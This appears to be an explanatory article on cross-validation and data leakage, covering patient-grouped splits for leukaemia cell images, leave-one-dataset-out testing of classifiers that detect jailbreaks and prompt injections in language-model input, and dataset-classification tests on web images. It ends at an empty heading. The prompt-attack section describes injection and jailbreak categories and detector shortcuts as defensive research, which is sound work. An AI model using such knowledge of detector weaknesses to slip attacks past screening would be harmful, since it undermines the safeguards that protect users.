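Researchers with only one labelled dataset usually estimate a model's performance by cross-validation. If the classes are imbalanced, they often use stratified cross-validation, which keeps the class proportions the same in every fold. In a dataset of leukaemia cell images, stratified scores were still too high because cells from the same patient appeared in both the training and test data.

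### The k-fold and stratified procedures

In k-fold cross-validation, one shuffles the N examples and divides them into k folds of about equal size. A model trains on all folds but one and predicts the labels in the remaining fold. The procedure runs k times, each time with a new model and a different test fold, so every example gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it. The estimated error is the average over all N predictions,

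error = (1/N) × Σⱼ Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)),

where the inner sum runs over the examples in fold j, f₋ⱼ is the model trained without that fold, and L is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

Stratified cross-validation changes only how examples are assigned to folds. It groups the examples by class, shuffles each class and divides it evenly among the folds, so that each fold has nearly the same class proportions as the whole dataset.

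Suppose a dataset of 120 cases, 20 of them positive, is split into five folds. Stratified splitting puts 4 positives and 20 negatives in every fold. Random splitting also puts 4 positives in a fold on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1.6 (the variance is 24 × 1/6 × 5/6 × 96/119 = 2.69). About one random fold in 19 has at most one positive. Missing one positive lowers recall by 25 percentage points in a fold with four positives and by 100 points in a fold with one. If a fold has no positives, its recall is undefined. According to the documentation for *StratifiedGroupKFold*, a tool in the machine learning library scikit-learn, stratification "solves an engineering problem rather than a statistical one".

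*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) compares small random test sets with repeated stratified five-fold cross-validation on a dataset of this size, using figures constructed for teaching.

| | Accuracy: mean (SD) | Accuracy: range | Recall: mean (SD) | Recall: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random test sets of 18 cases | 87.8% (5.3) | 77.8–94.4% | 60.9% (18.7) | 25–100% |
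| 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold | 88.3% (1.2) | 85.8–90.8% | 60.0% (4.3) | 50–65% |

The averages are almost the same, but scores vary much more across the random test sets. The test set with the highest accuracy contained only one positive, so it provides hardly any information about recall.

The difference comes partly from stratification, which keeps class shares equal across test sets, and partly from testing every case. Each repetition of five-fold cross-validation tests all 120 cases, including all 20 positives, and would do so even without stratification. A single stratified test set of 18 cases would always contain three positives, but its recall could still only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

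### Splitting the cells by image or by patient

C-NMC 2019 is a public dataset of microscope images of single white blood cells, from a challenge to distinguish leukaemic cells from normal immature ones, which look similar. The dataset's page at The Cancer Imaging Archive, *C-NMC 2019* (2019), lists 10,661 training images from 73 people, 47 with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and 26 without. Each person contributed an average of 146 cells, all with the same label. The organisers warned in their announcement, the Signal Processing Society's *Classification of Normal versus Malignant Cells*, that "subject-level variability plays a key role".

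Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, tested how much the method of splitting these images matters. The EfficientNet-B0 network, pretrained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet, turned each image into 1,280 numbers. Albzour kept the network frozen, so it learned nothing from the cell images, and trained two classifiers on its output. LightGBM combines many small decision trees, and the support vector machine (SVM) here draws a curved boundary between the classes.

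Albzour then cross-validated both classifiers under two schemes, using the same images, features and number of folds. The stratified scheme assigned individual images to folds at random while preserving the class proportions. The grouped scheme kept all of each person's cells in the same fold.

| Classifier | AUROC, stratified by image | AUROC, grouped by patient |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.920 | 0.880 |
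| SVM | 0.916 | 0.878 |

Albzour reports an AUROC difference of 0.039 between the stratified and grouped schemes for both classifiers. LightGBM wrongly ranked 8% of pairs of a leukaemic and a normal cell under the stratified scheme and 12% under the grouped one. The grouped scheme did not have to preserve class shares, so the folds may also have differed somewhat in class balance, but this should have little effect on AUROC.

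The higher scores result from data leakage, meaning that a model had access during training to information it would not have in real use. Albzour expects more leakage in networks trained on the cell images themselves, because they can learn features specific to each patient, but did not test this.

Other papers that split C-NMC 2019 by image report accuracies of up to 97.9%. Albzour's best model, a version of EfficientNet-B0 trained on the cells, was 81.8% accurate on people whose images were not in its training data. Leakage may explain part of this gap, but the papers also used different models, and one of the image-split papers reports only 86.2%. The comparison between the two splitting schemes is better evidence of leakage because it used the same classifiers for both.

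### Why equal class shares do not prevent leakage

Stratification equalises the class balance, p(y), across folds, but it doesn't remove the dependence between examples. Cells from one person can share staining, imaging conditions and biological features unrelated to leukaemia. If one splits the images into five folds, a test cell from a person with 146 cells has about 116 others from that person in the training data, all with the same label as the test cell. A classifier can then score well by recognising the person, which doesn't help with a new patient.

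Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, isolated this effect in a simulation of radio recordings cut into short segments. Each of the two classes had eight recordings, and each segment consisted of 20 numbers. Only the first number carried information about the class, enough for an accuracy of about 65% at best. The other 19 contained a random offset that was shared by all segments of a recording and unrelated to the class. Shulman trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and compared two forms of stratified cross-validation, only one of which kept all segments of a recording in the same fold.

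| Size of the offset, relative to the noise | Accuracy, stratified | Accuracy, stratified and grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |

With the largest of these offsets, stratified cross-validation gives near-perfect scores on a task where no method can exceed 65% on new recordings. The classifier does no better than guessing on those recordings because it relies on the offsets instead of the one useful number.

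Shulman uses a theorem by Thomas Cover to explain when such memorisation is possible. If the offsets are large, the segments of each recording form a tight cluster, and a classifier only has to separate the cluster centres by label. In 19 dimensions, a flat boundary can always separate up to 19 centres, unless they line up in a special way. With 38 centres, the chance that it can separate them is one half. More flexible models can memorise more, and the random forest still reached 97% stratified accuracy with 64 recordings.

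C-NMC 2019 has more features (1,280) than people (73), so a flat boundary could separate each person's average cell by label. However, the stratified AUROC was 0.92 rather than close to 1, which suggests that cells from one person vary too much for these classifiers to recognise the person reliably.

The size of the effect varies widely in real data. Shulman also classified recordings of two types of drone, with four recordings of each. The average F1 score over the two types was 0.74 when segments from one recording could be in both the training and test sets, and 0.46, about the level of guessing, when whole recordings were held out. *EMFE* (2026), a paper on malaria detection, cites two studies in which splitting blood cells by patient instead of individually lowered accuracy, from 98.6% to 95.9% in one and from 96.9% to 78.0% in the other. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage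 Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a brain-scan study by Yağış and colleagues in which splitting image slices at random inflated accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets.

When a dataset has several images per patient, a random split almost inevitably puts images of the same patient in both the training and test data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined public benchmarks of brain tumour images derived from a collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients. In one benchmark, the study could trace 201 test images to this collection, and 192 of them had another slice from the same patient in the training data.

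### Group and stratified group cross-validation

Group cross-validation prevents this overlap by keeping all examples from one source, called a group, in the same fold. For C-NMC 2019, this would mean labelling each image with its patient, dividing the 73 patients among the folds, and then training and testing as in ordinary k-fold cross-validation.

Stratified group cross-validation is also meant to keep the class shares similar across folds. One method assigns groups from largest to smallest, putting each in the fold where it brings the class shares closest to those of the whole dataset. An exact balance is often impossible. The 26 people without leukaemia cannot be divided equally among five folds, and people contribute different numbers of cells. If a class occurs in fewer groups than there are folds, at least one fold will lack it. Baygin and colleagues recommend keeping groups whole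 even when this leaves the classes unbalanced.

The right way to group data for splitting depends on how people will use the model. A model for diagnosing new patients needs a split by patient. A model that adapts to one person before interpreting their later recordings can legitimately train on their earlier ones. If a hospital wants to use a model developed elsewhere, even a split by patient is too easy a test when the training and test sets include patients from the same hospitals.

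Grouping also does not prevent other kinds of leakage. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated 40 people with three measurements each and divided them into five stratified folds of eight people. A simple classifier had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. Adding a feature calculated from the labels, the share of each person's measurements that were positive, raised the AUROC to 0.92 with the same folds.

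The main cost of grouping is that it reveals how few independent examples a dataset has. Baygin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effective number,

N_eff ≈ N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the average number of examples per group and ρ is the correlation between examples in the same group. For 600 segments of brain recordings, with 20 from each of 30 people and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is about 48.

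Albzour's final test set had 1,867 images from 28 people who were not in the training data, or about 67 images per person. These would carry as much information as about 247 independent images if the correlation between images from the same person were 0.1, or about 55 if it were 0.5. Albzour did not measure this correlation, but resampled whole patients to estimate the uncertainty. The 95% interval for AUROC was 0.767 to 0.934 for the best model and 0.468 to 0.797 for the weakest, a small vision transformer. A test that treated the images as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷¹ for the difference between these two models, which greatly overstates the evidence from 28 people. The models may still differ even though their intervals overlap, because both were tested on the same patients. Resampling the difference between their scores would be a better test.

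More groups make the estimate more precise. In Shulman's simulation, the 95% interval for grouped accuracy extended about 13 points either side of the mean with two recordings per class, and 3 points with 32. Cutting each recording into more segments would not have had the same effect.

### How large the problem is compared with other leakage

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared several kinds of data leakage on 2,047 two-class tabular datasets. For each kind, Roth ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on the same data and measured the difference in AUROC.

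Textbooks warn against normalising features before splitting the data, for example by subtracting their mean, because the test examples then influence the mean. In Roth's experiments this made no measurable difference on average. Other preparatory steps that did not use the labels, such as removing outliers or compressing the features, changed AUROC by 0.001 or less. A chain of three such steps lowered it by 0.007. In a teaching example by Baygin and colleagues, early normalisation adds 5.8 points of accuracy, but they deliberately built the example from small batches that differ greatly.

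Choosing a model by its test score had a much larger effect. Picking the best of ten configurations on the test set raised AUROC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random. Roth estimates that at the typical dataset size of 1,900 rows, about 90% of this increase was luck and the rest came from choosing a better model. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised AUROC by 0.045. In a second experiment, the increase from ten seeds was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, whose result did not depend on the seed. The increase from choosing the best seed nearly disappeared in datasets with 5,000 rows or more.

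Copies of test examples in the training data also raised AUROC, by 0.013 to 0.026 at a duplication rate of 10%. The increase was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and largest for decision trees of unlimited size. This fits Albzour's expectation that more adaptable models would gain more from training on other cells from the same patient, although Roth did not test neural networks.

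The 0.039 difference in the leukaemia study is about as large as the effect of picking the best of ten configurations on the test set, and far larger than the effect of normalising too early. Roth's study provides little evidence of how common patient overlap is or how much it usually matters. Roth could test group leakage on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, where ignoring the groups raised AUROC by 0.01. Most public tables no longer contain the columns that identify patients or customers. Roth's correct procedure also used random stratified folds, so any hidden groups would have inflated both of the scores being compared.

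### Steady scores and comparable datasets

Stratification makes scores from one dataset steadier, but they can still be misleading. Roth calculated 95% confidence intervals from the spread of scores over five folds, using the usual formula. For only about 55% of datasets, the interval contained the AUROC measured on a separate half of the data. The formula treats the folds as independent, although any two of the five models share most of their training data.

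Stratification also does not make two datasets comparable, because it keeps each dataset's class proportions in every fold. If one dataset is 17% positive and another is 50% positive, their folds will have about the same proportions, and accuracy and precision will differ for the same reasons as before. Resampling both datasets to the same class balance would remove that difference, but not differences in content or labelling rules.

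In the C-NMC 2019 data, LightGBM and an SVM both scored lower on 28 new people than in cross-validation, even though the class balance was similar. Leukaemic cells make up 68% of the training images and 65% of the images from the new people. LightGBM's AUROC fell from 0.880 in grouped cross-validation to 0.744 on the new people, and the SVM's fell from 0.878 to 0.781. These drops of 0.136 and 0.097 are much larger than the 0.039 difference that came from mixing patients, and the SVM moved ahead of LightGBM. Chance may explain some of this, since there were only 28 new people. Still, neither form of cross-validation on the original 73 people predicted the lower scores. Finding them required a test on separate data, which is also the reason for holding out whole datasets.

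## Holding out whole datasets when testing prompt-attack classifiers

Developers of AI assistants often screen a language model's input with a classifier that labels text malicious or benign. Researchers typically train such a classifier on many public datasets and estimate its performance by cross-validation on the pooled prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared these estimates with scores on datasets left out of training entirely. For four language models, the cross-validated AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher.

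### Eighteen datasets in one benchmark

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads, such as emails) and attempts to extract secret information. For most tests, Fomin merged two datasets about extracting a password because they use identical instructions to the model, leaving 17 datasets. The totals below are calculated from the dataset sizes.

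| Kind of dataset | Datasets | Prompts | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly malicious | 6 | 23,120 | 100% |
| Wholly benign | 5 | 40,922 | 0% |
| Mixed | 6 | 40,992 | 63% |

Fomin ran each prompt through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its activations, the 4,096 numbers that the last layer computes at the end of the user's message. A logistic regression then multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results and converted the sum into a probability that the prompt was malicious. Training this kind of classifier, called a linear probe, changes the regression's weights but not the language model.

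### Recognising the source instead of the attack

In a single-class dataset, anything that identifies the source also identifies the label. For example, the benchmark includes 10,000 emails from the Enron corpus, all benign. A classifier can label them correctly by recognising their format, without learning anything about attacks, and might then miss a malicious email in the same format.

Neither the near-even balance of the pooled data nor stratification prevents this. As with the leukaemia cells, random splitting puts examples from every source in both the training and test data, so the link between source and label is the same in both.

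Based on the dataset sizes, a classifier could reach 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.97 using this link alone. It would need to know only which dataset each prompt came from, and would use the malicious share of that dataset as its score. It would be right about every prompt in the single-class datasets, which make up 61% of the benchmark, and would predict the more common label in the mixed ones.

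Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this problem confounding by provenance. For features that have no direct connection with the label, they write the prediction as

P(label | features) = Σ P(label | source) × P(source | features),

where the sum runs over the sources. Suppose that a quirk of formatting means a prompt has a 90% chance of coming from a wholly malicious dataset and a 10% chance of coming from one that is 40% malicious. The probability that the prompt is malicious is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, even though the quirk has nothing to do with attacks. The prediction fails once the class shares of the sources change. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a hospital first supplies notes chosen because they are likely to mention drug abuse, and later supplies routine notes. A model trained on the first kind would overestimate drug abuse in the second.

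### Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation is group cross-validation with each dataset as its own fold. Each classifier trains on all datasets but one and scores every prompt in the one left out, so none of its training data comes from the same source as the test prompts. Researchers can calculate accuracy separately for each dataset or pool the scores to calculate a single AUROC. The method was used in other fields before Fomin applied it to prompt attacks.

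| Language model | AUROC, stratified cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap is the paper's figure, although the two rounded scores differ by 16.9 points.)

With Llama, the share of malicious-benign pairs that the classifier ranked wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8% when whole datasets were held out. Test sets from the same sources as the training data didn't reveal this problem. On the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, the classifier ranked only 0.3% of pairs wrongly (an AUROC of 0.997).

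Cross-validation also hid differences between the language models. Their cross-validated scores were within 0.003 of each other, with Llama last. On held-out datasets, their scores spanned 0.091, and Llama came second. For the other three models, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use based on accuracy on the held-out datasets, so their held-out scores may be slightly too high.

The gap varied greatly between datasets. The next table compares accuracy on the six official test sets with accuracy when each dataset was left out of training entirely. Both use Llama and a threshold of 0.5.

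| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts. The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its accuracy has a standard error of almost four points, and the gap between the two deepset accuracies could easily be due to chance.

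### The gap on mixed-class datasets

The gap remains when single-class datasets are excluded. Fomin compared the two protocols on five of the six mixed-class datasets, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are malicious. Accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the source was held out, with gaps from 3.4 to 22.2 points.

About half of the jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so a classifier that could recognise only a prompt's source would be right about half the time. With other jayavibhav prompts in the training data, the classifier was right 94.5% of the time, so it must have learned differences between malicious and benign prompts in that dataset. Its accuracy fell to 69.1% when it was trained on only the other 16 datasets, which means it didn't learn all of those differences from them.

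The 12.5-point gap is in accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC. Fomin also reports an accuracy gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this doesn't fit the main results. The main classifier was 63.1% accurate on BIPIA when it was held out, so the gap there could be at most 36.9 points, and the average over all six datasets at most about 21. The appendix with these figures may have used a different version of the classifier. As a rough check of the 12.5 points, the gaps for the four mixed-class datasets in the table above average about 15 points when weighted by dataset size, so the conclusion holds for the main classifier too.

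### Raw activations and sparse features

Fomin also compared raw activations with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as input to the classifier. An SAE is a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number, or feature, ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. For Llama, the list has 131,072 numbers, of which about 47 are non-zero at a time.

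| Language model | Held-out accuracy, raw activations | Held-out accuracy, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Raw activations did better than SAE features with Llama but worse with Gemma, so a researcher who tested only one language model could draw the wrong general conclusion. Even the Llama result depends heavily on one dataset, BIPIA, where the classifier was 63.1% accurate with raw activations and 26.1% accurate with SAE features. Without BIPIA, raw activations would lead by about 2.3 points instead of 7.3. SAE features had the higher accuracy on 9 of the 17 datasets.

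The 0.5 threshold may also have contributed to the reversal. Gemma had a slightly higher AUROC than Llama on held-out datasets, but its accuracy with raw activations was 13.5 points lower, which suggests that the threshold was a poor one for Gemma. The reversal might not appear when comparing AUROCs.

### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

To test whether the activations contain information about the source, Fomin trained a classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right for 96.6% of prompts with SAE features and 89.1% with raw activations. Guessing evenly among 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always naming the largest about 14%. A prompt-attack classifier could therefore use the source to predict the label, but this result doesn't show that it does.

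Fomin then tried seven ways to reduce the dependence on the source, the first six with Llama and the last with Gemma. The reported changes appear to be in accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Fix | Change in points |
|---|---|
| DANN, which trains features not to reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
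| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of their dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing 22 features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

None of these changes is close to the 12.5-point accuracy gap on the mixed-class datasets. Fomin found no settings for DANN that gave a stable improvement, but did not search all possible settings.

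Removing the 16 directions lowered accuracy, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. The directions that identify the source therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks. The effect varied by dataset, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on llmail, a set of emails with planted instructions, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the instructions are in the output of software tools.

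To choose which features to remove in the last fix, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn. He counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out at least one dataset reduced its weight to half or less. This rule flagged 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. But it can also flag features that detect real attacks. Mosscap contains nearly all the password-extraction prompts, so a feature that detects password extraction would probably lose weight when Mosscap is left out. Removing the 14 features from the Llama classifier lowered its average AUROC on mixed-class datasets by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

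It may be better to change the training data itself. Tan and colleagues found that sampling the training data so that source and label are unrelated works well compared with more elaborate methods. A wholly malicious dataset has no benign prompts to sample, so this is impossible unless someone collects or writes them.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did this for conversations in which an AI agent reads planted instructions, adding the same conversations without the instructions and harmless notices in the same format. At a threshold of 0.5, the median share of instruction-free conversations that their classifier flagged fell from 59% to 17% in applications it had trained on, and from 39% to 6% in new ones. However, the classifier also missed more attacks in new applications, where the share of unformatted attacks it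 flagged fell from 89% to 58%.

### What the pooled AUROC mixes together

In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, a different classifier scores each dataset, and these classifiers may use the scale from 0 to 1 differently. Suppose one classifier gives malicious prompts 0.4 and benign ones 0.1, while another gives malicious prompts 0.9 and benign ones 0.6. Each ranks its own dataset perfectly. But if the datasets have equal numbers of prompts in each class, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the first classifier's malicious prompts score below the second's benign ones.

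In Fomin's benchmark, judging by the dataset sizes, only about 2% of the malicious-benign pairs behind the pooled AUROC come from the same dataset. The other 98% compare scores from two separately trained classifiers, and those scores may be on different scales. In stratified cross-validation, by contrast, the classifiers train on nearly the same mix of data, so their scores should be on similar scales. Some of the 8.4-point gap may come from mismatched scales rather than worse detection.

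Fomin's results suggest that the scales do differ, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a 2026 study of probes for harmful requests, also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another. Two of Fomin's classifiers also differ much more in accuracy than in pooled AUROC. A small neural network on raw activations was 80.1% accurate, 5.6 points better than the logistic regression on SAE features, but their pooled AUROCs were 0.841 and 0.838.

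Holding out a single-class dataset also changes the class balance of the training data. Without mosscap, 41% of the remaining prompts are malicious, and without Enron 52% are. A classifier tested on malicious prompts has therefore seen relatively few of them in training, which tends to lower the scores it gives them. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) show in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that this effect can be large when each test set is a single example. On random data, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23, when a fair test would give 0.5. Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in every training run, which should remove most of this bias but doesn't put the classifiers' scores on a common scale.

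Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset avoids mixing scores from different classifiers, but it works only for the six datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts. AUROC on these ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for safeguard. The other 11 datasets each contain only one class, so they have no AUROC. Accuracy on a wholly malicious dataset is the true positive rate, which doesn't reflect false positives. Deepset v2, a released detector that Fomin tested, caught 99.8% of harmful requests but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

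The 98.9% accuracy on InjecAgent is hard to interpret because all the benchmark's prompts are malicious and it has no comparable set of harmless tool outputs. The classifier may detect the planted instructions, or it may flag any prompt in this format. The false positive rate on ordinary text wouldn't show which. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of harmless emails but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from one benchmark and 66.9% from another.

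### Shortcuts, new attacks and different labels

A classifier may do worse on a held-out dataset because that dataset contains a kind of attack absent from the others, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier relied on shortcuts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a random split of prompts built from shared templates, and 75.5% when three types of attack were withheld from training. That drop is about as large as the largest in Fomin's table, even though only types of attack were withheld, not whole datasets.

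Fomin also held out entire categories. Accuracy on the two datasets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, was 71.1% when only one of them was left out of training and 44.6% when both were. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can therefore overestimate a classifier's accuracy on an entirely new kind of attack.

The held-out dataset may also follow a different labelling rule. Fomin's malicious class covers several things that other researchers treat separately. Kale and Vishwanath, for example, count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something that its user did not request, so the right label depends on the user's request as well as the text. If one dataset labels all role-play as malicious and the others do not, a classifier trained on the others will seem to make mistakes on it, even if it applies the rule it was trained on perfectly. One simple check is to look for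 identical prompts that different datasets label differently, as Goehausen and Sousa (2026) do in *Gate AI* when testing their company's detector. Fomin found exact duplicates across datasets, but all were benign prompts in wholly benign datasets, so none had conflicting labels. These duplicates still mean that some test prompts remain in the training data even when their own dataset is held out.

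Stronger evidence for shortcuts comes from experiments that change the prompts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one benign and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on prompts from the same sources, but at most 43.4% on AdvBench and 30.5% on HarmBench. They then had a language model replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious, but correctly labelled at least 83% of paraphrases of the same harmless content. These probes evidently relied on how a prompt was phrased. Fomin's classifiers were trained on many more sources, so they may have relied on phrasing less.

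### Dependence on the choice of datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation treats the available datasets as examples of the data a classifier will later be used on. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how well this works with heart recordings from five sources. They set one source aside, used the other four to estimate a model's AUROC, and measured it on the fifth. Averaged over the five choices, stratified cross-validation overestimated AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the model. Leaving out one source at a time gave average errors between −0.03 and +0.004. Individual estimates could still be far off, with a standard deviation of 0.137 for one of the neural networks. The method can also slightly underestimate performance, because each test model trains on one source fewer than the final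 model.

Prompt datasets are more varied than heart recordings, so 17 of them provide limited evidence about a new one. Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for Llama's pooled AUROC, but this interval treats the prompts as independent. Accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6% and averaged 80.6%. If the datasets were a random sample, the standard error of this average would be about four percentage points.

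The datasets are not a random sample, which Fomin names as a limitation. If they were built in similar ways, the method understates how much performance will drop in real use. If they don't resemble real traffic, the error can go in either direction. Kale and Vishwanath give an example of the first problem. They trained classifiers on two simulated applications and tested them on two others with different tools, data and tasks. A classifier that used only position in the conversation and text length still had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. In all four applications, the planted instructions came at predictable points and usually made the text longer, so holding out applications did not expose the shortcut. When they compared each attack with the same conversation without the instructions, this classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

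Fomin also notes that the method needs one training run per dataset, which takes little compute for logistic regression but can take too much for large models, and that it doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt to the classifier. Fomin recommends choosing datasets that cover a range of attack types and formats, and using a dataset classifier to check how easily the sources can be told apart.

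## Testing whether web image collections can be told apart

A dataset classifier, such as the one Fomin trained on prompts, predicts which dataset an example came from. Given images from three large web collections, such classifiers identify the right collection about 85% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Researchers disagree about how much of this accuracy comes from what the images show and how much from traces left by storage and resizing.

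### The classifier two-sample test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use a dataset classifier to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of examples from both datasets and label each one with its source.
2. Shuffle the examples and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
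4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Calculate how often guessing would give an accuracy at least this high.

If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than chance on held-out examples. The number of right answers among n examples then follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, so the accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 51% is two standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do at least this well only about 2.3% of the time, so the difference between the datasets is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

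It is also too small to matter for most comparisons. The highest accuracy any classifier can reach in telling apart two equally sized samples is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance, the smallest share of one dataset you would have to replace to match the other's distribution. If that highest accuracy is 51%, d is 0.02. A benchmarked model's expected accuracy can then differ between the datasets by at most two points, as long as both follow the same labelling rule. The difference reaches two points only if the model gets every replaced example right and every replacement wrong. This limit doesn't hold if a better dataset classifier would have scored above 51%, because a measured accuracy gives only a minimum for d.

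A small test can also miss a real difference. If a classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, Lopez-Paz and Oquab give the approximate probability of detecting the difference as

power = Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% test. For a true accuracy of 51%, the power is 16% with 1,000 held-out examples, 64% with 10,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. Holding out more examples leaves fewer for training, which may lower the classifier's accuracy.

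One can shuffle the source labels many times and see how high the accuracy gets by chance, instead of using the binomial formula. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that one must train a new classifier after every shuffle, because training is part of the procedure being tested.

The main advantage of this test is that accuracy is easy to interpret. Other tests, such as those based on maximum mean discrepancy, give a distance whose size means little by itself. The dataset classifier's most confident predictions also show which examples differ most between the datasets.

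### From twelve datasets to three web collections

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced dataset classification to computer vision as a game called "Name That Dataset!". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets. It identified the correct dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets contained mostly street scenes and others mostly single objects, which made the task easier. But a classifier given only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For example, Caltech-101 had mostly side views of cars, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

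These differences came with large drops in performance when models were tested on datasets they weren't trained on. Torralba and Efros trained models to find images containing cars on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. Mean average precision was 53.4% on the dataset a model was trained on and 27.5% on the others. Every test had 50 positives and 1,000 negatives, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the drop.

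Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and more varied collections. YFCC contains photos from Flickr, CC contains captioned images from the internet, and DataComp contains images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A network trained on a million images from each collection was 84.7% accurate on new images. Liu and He also tried all 20 combinations of three collections from a group of six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7% and was above 80% for 16 of the combinations.

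As a control, a network was trained to distinguish three samples drawn from YFCC alone. It could memorise the training images, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, the level of chance. The high accuracy on the real collections must therefore come from actual differences between them.

People found the task hard. Liu and He asked 20 researchers to classify 100 images each and let them look through labelled examples for as long as they liked. Their mean accuracy was 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. A network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

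Liu and He considered whether the networks were using low-level traces that people would not notice, such as the effects of image compression. Adding noise, blurring the images or changing their colours lowered accuracy only to between 75% and 81%, so they concluded that the networks used more than these traces. They also argued that a network could not directly use an image's original resolution, because every image was first resized and cropped to 224 by 224 pixels.

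### Traces of the original resolution

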